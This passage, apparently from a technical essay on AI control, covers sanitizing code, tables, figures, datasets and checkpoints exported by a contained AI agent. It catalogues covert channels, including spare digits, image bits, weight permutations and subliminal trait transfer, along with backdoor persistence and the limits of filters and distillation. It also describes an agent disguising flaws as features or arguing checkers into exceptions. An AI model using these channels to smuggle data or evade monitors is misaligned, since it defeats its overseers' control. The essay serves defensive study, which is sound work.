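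Evidence from large code translations is about accidental flaws rather than planted ones. Bun was translated from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allowed. Anthropic reports that a test of 2,000 repeated builds with Bun used 609 megabytes of memory after the translation, down from 6,745. Changing the language can therefore remove a class of flaws even when the program's structure stays the same. About 4 percent of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks. A more direct test of re-implementation would be to plant known backdoors in programs, have a trusted model rewrite the programs from descriptions, and count how many backdoors survive.

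An agent could also describe a flaw as a feature, for example by writing that the program should skip a security check for certain files because the check is slow. The trusted model may faithfully include this exception. Because a description is much shorter than a program, a person can question every line of it. Operators can also remove a feature, repeat the experiment, and leave the feature out if accuracy and speed do not change. Neither precaution catches a flaw in the method itself. If the three-line rule produces models that fail on rare inputs, every correct implementation of it will produce such models too.

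### Several authors and diverse double-compiling

Operators can give the same description to several trusted models and compare the resulting programs. If the programs behave differently, the description is probably ambiguous or one of the models made a mistake. If they all behave the same way but the agent's program behaves differently, the agent's program may do something its description omits, which is worth investigating. Operators should release only one version, chosen by a rule they set in advance.

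Agreement between independently written programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently from the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. A difficult passage in the specification can mislead several programmers in the same way. For language models, training on similar text is another source of shared mistakes.

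Re-implementation also depends on the tools that turn the new source code into a running program. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed that reading source code does not protect against a corrupt compiler. He had altered a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, and to insert the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete every trace from the compiler's source code, and later versions would still insert the backdoor.

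Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analyses a way to detect this attack that Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. It applies to a suspect compiler and its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it:

1. Compile the parent's source code with a separate, trusted compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare the new compiler with the suspect one, bit for bit.

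Two different compilers almost never produce identical files, so it may seem odd to expect a match. But the first step produces a program that only has to behave like the parent. If it does, it will produce the same output as the parent when it compiles the same source code, and that output is the compiler under test. Wheeler proves that a match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, given these main premises:

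- The trusted compiler, the computers that run the procedure, the tool that compares the files and the means of obtaining them contain nothing malicious that would affect the result.
- The trusted compiler gives the parent's source code the meaning that its author intended, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output.

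The trusted compiler can be slow, and it can contain malicious code if that code does not affect this test. Wheeler applied the procedure to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one. A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

Operators need this procedure if the agent exports a compiler, or if AI agents helped build the tools that the operators rely on. They do not need it for an ordinary training script if they use compilers and libraries that the agent never touched. The procedure cannot test the trusted model that writes the new code. It relies on a bit-for-bit comparison, and two good authors will write different programs from the same English description because the description does not have one exact meaning.

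### Whether a weaker model can write the program

Operators use a contained agent because it can do things that their trusted models cannot. A trusted model may therefore be unable to reproduce the agent's code, even from a good description. Tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how serious this problem is. In *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, models try to rebuild 25 programs so that the output exactly matches that of the originals. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four models tried to reproduce results from 100 machine learning papers, including 33 whose authors had released no code.

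| Test | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Documentation, sample tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read | 56% of tasks solved |
| Yang and colleagues | Documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read | No program fully rebuilt; 95% of tests passed on 3% of programs |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, papers without code | The paper and public datasets | 15% of results reproduced |

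The first figure is for Claude Opus 4.7 and dates from the test's launch in June, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The same model rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, but models also rebuilt programs that showed no signs of memorization and failed on some that did.

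Opus 4.7 also had the best result in *ProgramBench*, but it passed 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of the programs. A difference in effort probably explains much of the gap with *MirrorCode*. Yang and colleagues stopped each run after six hours, and the model's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program. One large *MirrorCode* task took 19 days and cost $2,600. A laboratory that wants to export an important program can give a trusted model more than six hours.

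Both tests also make the task easier by letting the model run the original program without limit. Operators cannot allow this with the agent's program, because every output would convey the agent's choices to the model without going through the description. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) uses a stricter setup, in which the coding agent receives a public specification and three worked examples, and hidden programs grade the result. Operators could use the same setup as long as they choose the examples themselves.

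The 15 percent in *RECLAIM* comes from conditions closer to those of a trusted model that has only a description. The four models were also mostly mid-tier, as a trusted model might be. But the figure understates how well they can write code from a specification, because each model also had to set up the experiment and reproduce the published number within a tolerance. The models gave up early on many attempts, and failed attempts across all 100 papers used an average of 29 percent of their computing budget. The most common error was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Operators could correct both habits with better instructions.

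Older and better-known methods may be easier to reimplement from a specification. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) bases its conclusion on twelve runs with four papers, three of them from 2016 and 2017. The agents had probably encountered those methods in training, which would not be true of a method that a contained agent had just invented.

People also find it hard to rebuild a method from a paper alone. In one long effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that human experts scored 41 percent and the best AI agent 27 percent on PaperBench, an earlier test of replication from scratch. Replication is hard partly because papers leave out practical details, which *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) calls tacit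 knowledge. A contained agent can supply those details on request, but each detail gives the agent another choice, so operators should again ask yes-or-no questions where they can.

The contained agent has also already done the hardest part, finding the method. A modest model, or a person, could write the three-line update rule in minutes. For larger programs, operators can divide the description into parts and have a separate author write and test the code for each. They can also ask for a plain version that gives the same results as the agent's optimized code but runs more slowly. Some programs will still be too difficult to rewrite, perhaps because their speed is the discovery or because nobody can briefly explain why they work. Operators then have to either keep the code inside or export a canonicalized copy, with the free choices and possible backdoors that it retains.

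## Datasets, numerical results and figures

A trusted model can restate a paper or rewrite a program, but it cannot reword a measurement. Operators can instead drop the measurement's meaningless digits or repeat it themselves. Figures and datasets are harder to sanitize because they contain far more numbers, and a dataset can also change the models that other people train on it.

### Spare digits

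Suppose a table lists a score of 0.8473 with a standard error of 0.005. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move if someone repeated the experiment, so a repeat could easily give 0.8431 or 0.8502. The last two digits are nearly meaningless, and the agent can set them to any of 100 values without moving the score by more than one standard error. Each cell can therefore hold log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. The 60 cells of the running example could hold about 400 bits, and a table of 200 cells about 1,300.

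Operators can remove most of this capacity for hidden information by rounding each number to a step about the size of its uncertainty, so that 0.8473 becomes 0.85. If the agent can shift the original score by one standard error either way, it can still pick between 0.84 and 0.85, which leaves about one bit per cell, or 200 bits in the larger table. Coarser rounding would remove more, but it would hide real differences between methods.

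The operators should calculate the standard errors themselves, since an agent could keep more digits by understating them. They should also recalculate averages from the rounded cells, because an average of the unrounded cells, printed to four decimals, could restore some of the information that rounding removed.

Rounding scores can also erase a real difference between two methods. Methods tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the difference between their scores may be more certain than either score. Operators can export that difference as a separate number, rounded according to its own standard error, and still round the two scores coarsely.

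### Reruns and choices made in advance

Rerunning the experiment removes the agent's control over the digits. After the agent hands in its code, the operators draw new random seeds, run the experiment once and release the result, whatever it is. Their own evaluation program must calculate the scores, because the agent's program could print digits the agent had chosen. The operators can then release all four decimals, although the last two still mean little.

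The results table covers 15 trained models, five methods at three sizes, and retraining them all may take too much compute. Retesting the existing models takes far less, but the agent chose which trained models to submit, so it can still influence their scores to some extent. As a compromise, the operators could retrain only the five smallest models. The agent would then have no influence over 20 of the table's 60 numbers. After rounding, the other 40 could still carry about 40 bits from the agent.

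Having trusted software draw the seeds and record the scores during the original experiments takes even fewer resources. The agent then never handles the numbers, but it may still choose which of them to report. If it reports five runs out of ten, it can choose among 252 selections, which is enough to encode about eight bits. Choosing between the mean and the median adds another bit. Operators can remove these choices by deciding beforehand that the table will give, for instance, the mean of all completed runs and the number that crashed.

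Medical researchers sometimes change the main outcome of a study after it has begun. In *Silent outcome switching*, the UK Research Integrity Office explains that it generally regards undeclared changes as a breach of accepted standards. When an AI agent makes such a change, declaring it protects readers from a misleading result but doesn't stop the agent from hiding a message in its choice of outcome. Operators should therefore make these changes themselves.

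### Leaks without intent

Values that an agent makes up can reveal a secret even if the agent isn't trying to reveal it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused every direct request. The researchers then made harmless requests on other subjects and trained a decoder for each model to guess the secret from that model's answers.

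In the best setting for each model, the decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered 82 percent from Opus and 44 percent from Gemini, but did no better than chance with GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak mainly to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it is protecting, which makes its absence informative. Replacing a one-line instruction with a longer confidentiality policy raised the share of digits recovered from Opus from 5 percent to 64 percent.

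The attack works only if the decoder knows how long the secret is and the instructions single out a value to protect. The figures are the best results across 18 kinds of request, and a laboratory that exports one paper a week gives an observer much less output to analyze than a chat service does. Even so, operators should use a random number generator to fill in example values, test inputs and invented identifiers. Keeping secrets out of the agent's working memory is safer than telling it to protect them.

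### How secure research environments check outputs

Health services and statistical offices already check research results for hidden disclosures, to protect the people in the data. They let approved researchers analyse confidential records in a trusted research environment, a computer system cut off from other networks. *The inadvertently revealing statistic* describes how researchers must ask the service to release their results rather than taking them out directly. Ritchie and Springbett's *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks* gives the example of a table of earnings in a small village, which could reveal the income of its highest earner.

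The Safe Researcher Training (2025) slides list three dangers in tables of counts:

- **Low counts.** A cell that describes very few people may identify them.
- **Differencing.** Two harmless tables may reveal someone when a reader subtracts one from the other. If a county has 34 patients with a disease and the same county without one village has 33, the village has one patient.
- **Class disclosure.** If everyone in a group shares an attribute, knowing that someone belongs to the group reveals it.

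Checkers suppress cells, add noise or round numbers. UK LLC, which links long-running population studies to official records, rejects any output with a count below ten, including zero, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. It also asks researchers to suppress other cells if a reader could use them to work out the missing count. In *Applying statistical disclosure control*, OpenSAFELY sets the limit at seven patients and tells researchers to recalculate row and column totals after removing a cell.

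With a contained agent, the researcher is the main worry, so some of these rules become more useful and others less.

| Rule for confidential data | Effect on a message hidden by the researcher |
|---|---|
| Suppress small counts | Little, since large counts can hide a message too |
| Round numbers | Removes spare digits |
| Recalculate totals | Stops totals from restoring those digits |
| Compare each output with earlier ones | Exposes small changes between versions |
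| Release only the results needed | Leaves fewer cells to hide anything in |
| Ignore the quality of the research | None, and it lets false findings through |

*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises checkers to look only for disclosure risk. This makes sense when journals and colleagues will review the research later. But operators of a contained agent can't leave accuracy to others, because the agent could cause harm through a false finding.

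The riskiest statistics also differ. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, gives tables of counts as an example of high inherent risk. But a table of small whole numbers is fairly safe from hidden messages, while a single coefficient printed to 12 decimals has plenty of room for one.

Green and colleagues recommend a principles-based system, in which checkers use judgement. They rely heavily on training because researchers make mistakes in protecting confidentiality. A contained agent might use the checkers' discretion to argue for an exception, so a fixed rule is safer. UK LLC considers no exceptions to its threshold. A few services also limit how much material researchers can take out, which restricts hidden messages whatever their form.

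Checkers do look for deliberate concealment. Northern Ireland's health data service investigates hidden worksheets, text in the same colour as its background and data at the far edges of a spreadsheet, according to the Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026). It sanctions researchers who deliberately hide data, and possibly their institutions. Operators cannot count on sanctions to deter an AI agent, but they can copy another of the service's rules, which bars file types that its staff cannot fully check, whatever the files seem to contain. Researchers may rebuild such files outside the secure environment from results that have passed the checks.

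### Redrawing figures

The Honest Broker Service also advises researchers to clear the numbers behind a graph and, wherever possible, draw the graph outside the secure environment. This works well for contained agents because a chart exported as an image contains the agent's choices of colours, line widths, axis limits and label positions, as well as millions of pixel values. If the agent exports only a sanitized table, a trusted plotting program can make all the other choices from a fixed template. The agent may still need to request a type of chart, but picking from four types on either of two scales conveys at most three bits.

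The numbers behind a figure can be a bigger problem than its appearance. In a scatter plot of 5,000 points, one spare digit in each coordinate can hide about 33,000 bits. Operators can use trusted code to count the points in each square of a coarse grid and plot the counts instead, which usually preserves the pattern readers need. If individual outliers matter, someone can check them and add them separately.

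Diagrams need a different format. The agent can describe a model's structure as a list of named boxes and the arrows between them. The sanitizer replaces the names with standard terms and sorts the list, and a trusted program lays out the picture. The agent still decides what the diagram contains, but it no longer controls the position of every box.

### Images that cannot be redrawn

Photographs, microscope images and model-generated pictures are not drawn from a short table of data. For these, the monitor in Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* reduces colour precision. An ordinary image stores red, green and blue at 256 levels each. The monitor rounds every value to one of 64 evenly spaced levels, which changes it by at most two units, too little for a viewer to notice.

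Metere tested this on messages hidden in the two finest bits of colour detail. A decoder read both bits perfectly without treatment, but only at about chance (50 percent) with it. Rounding to 128 levels destroyed only the finer bit. Treating a random part of the image also worked less well. When the monitor rounded one randomly chosen colour per pixel to 128 levels, the decoder still read 83 percent of the finest bits correctly, because two thirds of them were untouched.

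The monitor also controls average brightness and image order, which pixel rounding misses. It adjusts each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, down from about eight. It puts each batch of images in a fixed order because the order of even four images could otherwise carry 4.6 bits. An agent can influence the hashes that Metere sorts by, so operators should assign the positions before the agent makes the images.

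The three-bit limit applies only to average brightness. Larger colour differences, shapes and visible patterns can still carry data, and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish a real picture from data drawn as one. With 64 levels per colour channel, a pixel can take 2¹⁸ values instead of 2²⁴, so the upper limit for an image of a million pixels drops only from 24 million bits to 18 million. Shrinking the image to 200 by 200 pixels would lower it to 720,000 bits, though this may destroy the detail that made the image worth exporting.

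Metere exempts images with a digital signature from an approved source, such as a trusted chart program. A signature proves which program produced the image but not that the data was clean, so operators should sign a chart only after sanitizing the table it was made from.

### Datasets that pass on traits

Suppose the agent in the running example also asks to export 50,000 worked mathematics problems that it wrote for training small models. If each problem has 30 bits of free choice, the dataset could carry 1.5 million bits to a confederate. The dataset could also change the models trained on it, even if no confederate ever reads it.

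In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. Code and mathematical reasoning transmitted traits too.

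In these experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. It shows that when the two share a starting point, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's output produces a similar shift in the student. A student that starts from another model represents concepts differently, so the same data has much less effect on it.

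Later experiments show that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences and compared them with controls whose teachers had no planted preference. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

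| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover small Pythia models. In three of these models, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer, so shuffling a dataset would not reliably remove a trait.

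The danger is therefore greatest when a developer trains its next model on data from an agent built on the same base. It extends beyond harmless preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never when the prompt contained a man's name. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which reveal more than the text alone. Operators should never export those probabilities. Text alone can still be enough, since another student became much better at counting letters by training on its teacher's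 ordinary answers.

### Why filtering and rewording are not enough

Training data can pass on a model's preferences even when it contains little suspicious content for a filter to find. Gisler and colleagues had a model set up to express a love of dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. A student model trained on them chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles, about two or three for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. For dolphins, the effect was still 18 points when the original sentences contained insults about them.

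The paraphraser in that experiment had the trait itself, so the result does not show that an agent's traits survive rewording by a paraphraser without them. It does mean that a trusted paraphraser may add traits of its own. More worryingly, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences planted in ordinary answers survived 11 defences, including rewording by another model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work attributes such transfer between different models to faint traces of the preference in the text's meaning. A faithful paraphrase would tend to preserve those traces.

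Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour, so it might find harmful examples that look innocent. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models, with three animal preferences per model. The best method worked well for one model's preference for dogs but much less well for its preference for elephants. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Masking the words where teacher models with different preferences would diverge usually worked better, but it required training those other teachers. All of these methods need someone to name the behaviour first, and operators may not know what trait their agent has.

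Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, offer a way to find an unknown trait. The teacher produces datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same model. The useful skills vary from task to task, whereas the trait should change every copy in much the same way. The method calculates

S⁻¹ × (average change in the model's parameters)

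where S is a matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets. The calculation favours directions in which all the copies moved by similar amounts. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units towards a trait, and by 10, 4 and 4 units towards a skill. The skill's average movement is six times larger. If the two vary independently, as they do here, the method in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and only 0.75 for the skill.

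Egan and colleagues tried this on ten tasks, estimating the direction from nine and testing it on the tenth. Removing that direction suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of ability where they measured it. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a trait nobody had thought to test for. But they used only one model and preferences set by a fixed instruction, and did not test backdoors. The method also returns a direction even when no trait exists, and an agent that behaved differently from one dataset to another could violate its main assumption. Operators can use it inside the environment as a screening test, but a negative result is not enough to approve a dataset for export.

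Defences during training are no more dependable. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalized students early in training for departing from the original model's predictions. With number sequences, this cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. In a separate mathematical reasoning test, transfer fell by about three quarters with little loss of accuracy on average. Feng and colleagues found that other common restrictions make transfer stronger. In their experiment, a student chose cats as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time when training could change all its parameters, but 87 percent of the time when training could change only a small added component. The operators also can't control how recipients train once a dataset is public.

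### Four ways to export a dataset

The alternatives to exporting the mathematics problems unchanged differ mainly in how much of the agent's own output they keep. The table uses illustrative figures of 10 bits of free choice for each question and 20 for each worked solution.

| Method | Bits left | Whose traits could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out the most suspicious tenth | 1,350,000 | The agent's |
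| Relabel: keep the questions, have a trusted model write the solutions | 500,000 | The trusted model's, and possibly the agent's |
| Regenerate everything with a trusted model from a short description | 40 | Mainly the trusted model's |
| Export only the recipe, a program that generates the problems | 40 | No model's, if a trusted author writes an ordinary program |

Filtering removes errors and obvious payloads, but everything it keeps still reflects the agent's choices. Relabelling is much better when recipients train only on the solutions, as they often do. The agent still selects the questions, however, and Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which selecting examples from an existing dataset was enough to pass on a preference.

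Regeneration gives a much stronger guarantee. A model trained on the new problems can learn no more about the agent than the 40-bit description contains, as with a program rewritten from a description. However, a weaker trusted model may be unable to solve the hardest problems. For those, operators can export the final answer without the working, provided that a trusted program can verify it and only one answer is correct.

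Sharing a recipe for a dataset instead of the data also avoids the trusted model's traits. The operators rewrite the generating program from a specification, supply the random seed and let recipients run it. This works for arithmetic problems, simulations and selections from public collections, such as every article longer than 500 words, but not for essays or conversations, which need a model to write them. To reproduce records of the agent's own experiments, recipients would have to pay to run the experiments again.

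## Trained model checkpoints

A checkpoint stores a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. It is the hardest artifact to sanitize because it is huge, nobody can read it, and no specification determines what the numbers should be. Two untampered training runs that differ only in their random seeds produce different weights but equally good models.

The lowest bit of a weight has almost no effect on how a model behaves. In a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, the lowest bits total 8.75 gigabytes. In the running example's billion-parameter checkpoint, they total 125 megabytes, more than three million times the 294 bits of free choice in the agent's draft of the paper. Weights usually have other spare bits too. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier experiments on smaller models in which researchers could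 overwrite 19 to 27 bits of every 32-bit weight without degrading performance.

### Four kinds of payload

A checkpoint can contain four kinds of payload, and each needs a different remedy.

| Payload | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the file loads | A program that copies the recipient's passwords | A file format that holds only numbers |
| Data stored in the weights | Part of a secret document | Overwriting or rounding the numbers and shuffling their order |
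| Backdoor | Insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase | Distillation or retraining, and sometimes further training |
| Disposition | Advice that quietly favours one company | Retraining on data that does not teach it |

A disposition is a general tendency in a model's behaviour that needs no trigger. Changing the file format or shuffling the weights leaves the model's answers essentially the same, so neither step removes backdoors or dispositions.

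### Files that run code

Many checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can start any program. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of models on Hugging Face in which researchers manually confirmed 14 malicious files.

A trusted program on an isolated machine should convert the checkpoint to a format such as safetensors, which holds raw numbers and a short header with their names and shapes. The program should use standard names in a fixed order and leave out optional notes. Recipients should then load the file with published model code and a public tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. The safe format would not protect them if they used code supplied by the agent.

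A file that contains only numbers can still hide data. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) hid an animated image of about 700 kilobytes in Mistral 7B and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file.

### Data in the order of the weights

Wood and Stringer hid the image entirely in the order of the model's internal units. Each layer of a language model has thousands of units that work in parallel. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, does not change what the layer computes, so the units can be put in any order. The order of n units can hold log₂(n!) bits, which is about 62,000 bits for the 5,632 units in each layer of TinyLlama. TinyLlama, which is about the size of the model in the running example, can hold 173 kilobytes in total this way. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model can hold 3.8 megabytes.

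Operators can remove this message by shuffling the units at random. Shuffling is safer than sorting here because the agent could influence any property the sanitizer sorted by. In exact arithmetic, the shuffled model would give identical answers, but computers round sums slightly differently when the order changes. In TinyLlama, the most likely next word stayed the same about 99 percent of the time, and shuffling changed the model's predictions less than the mildest forms of rounding in common use.

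The shuffle has to cover the whole model. An earlier method moved only about 60 percent of a language model's parameters, and when Wood and Stringer tested it, data hidden in the part that represents vocabulary survived every time. Their own method moved every parameter and prevented recovery of the hidden data in every trial. But shuffling moves numbers without changing them, so operators should combine it with a method that alters the numbers.

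### Rounding, noise and pruning

Foundjem and colleagues compared ways of destroying data in the low bits of 32-bit weights. They hid two real pieces of malware in the lowest 19 bits of each weight in four small models, two for text and two for images. Before they applied any of these methods, a decoder could read essentially every hidden bit.

| Treatment | Bits still read correctly | Change in accuracy (points) |
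|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the lowest 19 bits | 50% | 0.1 |
| Round to 8 bits | 50% | 0.1 |
| Train further on 256 clean examples | 55% | 0.4 |
| Add random noise | 69% | Under 0.1 |
| Flip some bits at random | 97% | Under 0.1 |

Overwriting works for the same reason as fixing a free choice. The new bits do not depend on the old ones, so they carry no information about the message, whatever error-correcting code the agent used. Overwriting took 54 milliseconds per model, compared with 13 seconds for further training.

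After further training, hidden bits can still be recovered with 55 percent accuracy, which is a more serious leak than it appears. The formula for random bit flips gives a capacity of about 0.006 bits per position. A model with 100 million weights has 1.9 billion such positions, so about 1.5 megabytes could still get through if the errors were independent.

The guarantee for overwriting covers only the bits that the sanitizer overwrites. Rounding the running example's checkpoint to 8 bits per weight leaves a one-gigabyte file, and rounding to 4 bits leaves 500 megabytes. An agent that knows the rounding rule could hide data by choosing among the values that survive it. How much it could hide depends on how many different sets of rounded weights would work equally well, and nobody knows that number for a large model. The models in this test had at most 125 million parameters, and the researchers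 did not measure the effect on accuracy in 16-bit models.

Sanitization worked less well in tests with more robust hiding methods. *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports that data spread thinly across a model survived light further training, 16-bit rounding and the removal of half the weights. *MEASER* (2025) found that randomizing enough low bits to destroy such a payload sharply degraded the model.

Pruning a model usually means setting its smallest weights to zero. This erases whatever those weights held, but the agent influences which weights are smallest. If half of a model's billion weights become zero, the pattern of zeros alone could hold up to about a billion bits. Operators could choose the pattern at random instead, but this would reduce accuracy much more.

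### Training a backdoor away

Further training on clean data can disrupt a delicate behaviour. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes models trained to leak secrets from their prompts through their choice of words. After about 1,500 ordinary training examples, the decoder's share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 percent, and it never recovered a complete secret.

Backdoors are often harder to remove because clean data never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't discourage the response. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could persist through safety training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that backdoors designed to last could survive training on a series of new tasks.

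Alternatively, operators can train the model to ignore a trigger they know, in the hope that it stops responding to others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put several backdoors into each of six models and removed them one at a time. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence survived almost every removal aimed at another type. A control run of the same length on clean text affected none of the backdoors.

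Operators can counter a malicious backdoor by planting a harmless one and then training the model to ignore the harmless one's trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on an eight-billion-parameter model that used software tools. The original backdoors made it take actions such as transferring money or deleting files. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the harmless backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the model to ignore the harmless backdoor's trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

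This is a promising way to reduce risk, but it does not guarantee that a checkpoint is clean. When the model had several original backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36 percent of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in a treated model's internal activity. They could measure success because they knew every original trigger, but operators who do not know the agent's trigger would have no comparable check. An agent could also design its backdoor to resist the treatment.

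### Distillation into a trusted starting model

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. To sanitize a checkpoint this way, operators keep the agent's model inside containment as the teacher and export only the student. The student should start from random weights or from a public model that the agent never touched.

The student can carry no more of the agent's message than the teacher's outputs do, as with a program rewritten from a description. If the operators write the prompts, and each answer allows as much free choice as the mathematics problems, 50,000 answers could carry at most 1.5 million bits, compared with 16 billion in the original checkpoint. The checkpoint's low bits and the order of its units never reach the student.

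A student model can learn from a teacher model's text or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and the difference matters for backdoors. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) made some teachers that refused requests containing a trigger and others that had trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. The table gives results for four students trained on answers to general instructions that didn't contain the trigger.

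| Student learned from | Refusals when the trigger was present | Average GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 0–1.5% | 26% |
| Teacher's text | 0–3% | 31% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 19–85.5% | 31% |

The backdoored teachers refused 99 to 100 percent of the time, so text passed on almost none of the backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) showed that ordinary backdoors do not reliably pass through distillation but specially designed ones can. The figures here are for a specially designed backdoor.

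Distillation lost much of the teachers' skill as well. The GPQA teachers scored 57 and 65 percent, so the students gained only about a seventh of their teachers' lead. Most of that lead probably came from having seen the test questions, and the prompts were not about science. Operators could choose prompts closer to the skill they want to keep, but they would probably still lose some of it.

They should also write the prompts themselves. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a trigger and had a refusal as the answer. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from those examples without any teacher, and refused 87 to 93 percent of the time when the trigger appeared at the end of a prompt. A smaller Qwen student did not learn it from the same number of examples when humans had written the answers to the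 other prompts, but it refused 62 percent of the time when the backdoored teacher had written them.

In the same study, the teachers scored 55–64 percent on a general knowledge test, while the distilled students scored 37–46 percent. Some of that loss comes from compression, since the students were about three to six times smaller. A student as large as the teacher would be a fairer test of distillation as a sanitizer.

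Operators can also suppress an unwanted ability in a model before distilling the model into a student. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that the ability was harder to restore in a student that started from random weights than in a model that had only gone through suppression.

Distillation gives less assurance against general dispositions than against backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a backdoor transfers poorly through text because it affects answers only when the trigger is present, whereas a broad property affects many answers. A general bias could therefore reach the student through text that fails to transfer a backdoor. Starting the student from a model unrelated to the teacher should reduce subliminal learning, but the student can still copy a bias that the answers openly express.

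### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Operators cannot always avoid these losses by testing the original checkpoint for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing cannot rule out a backdoor in some models.

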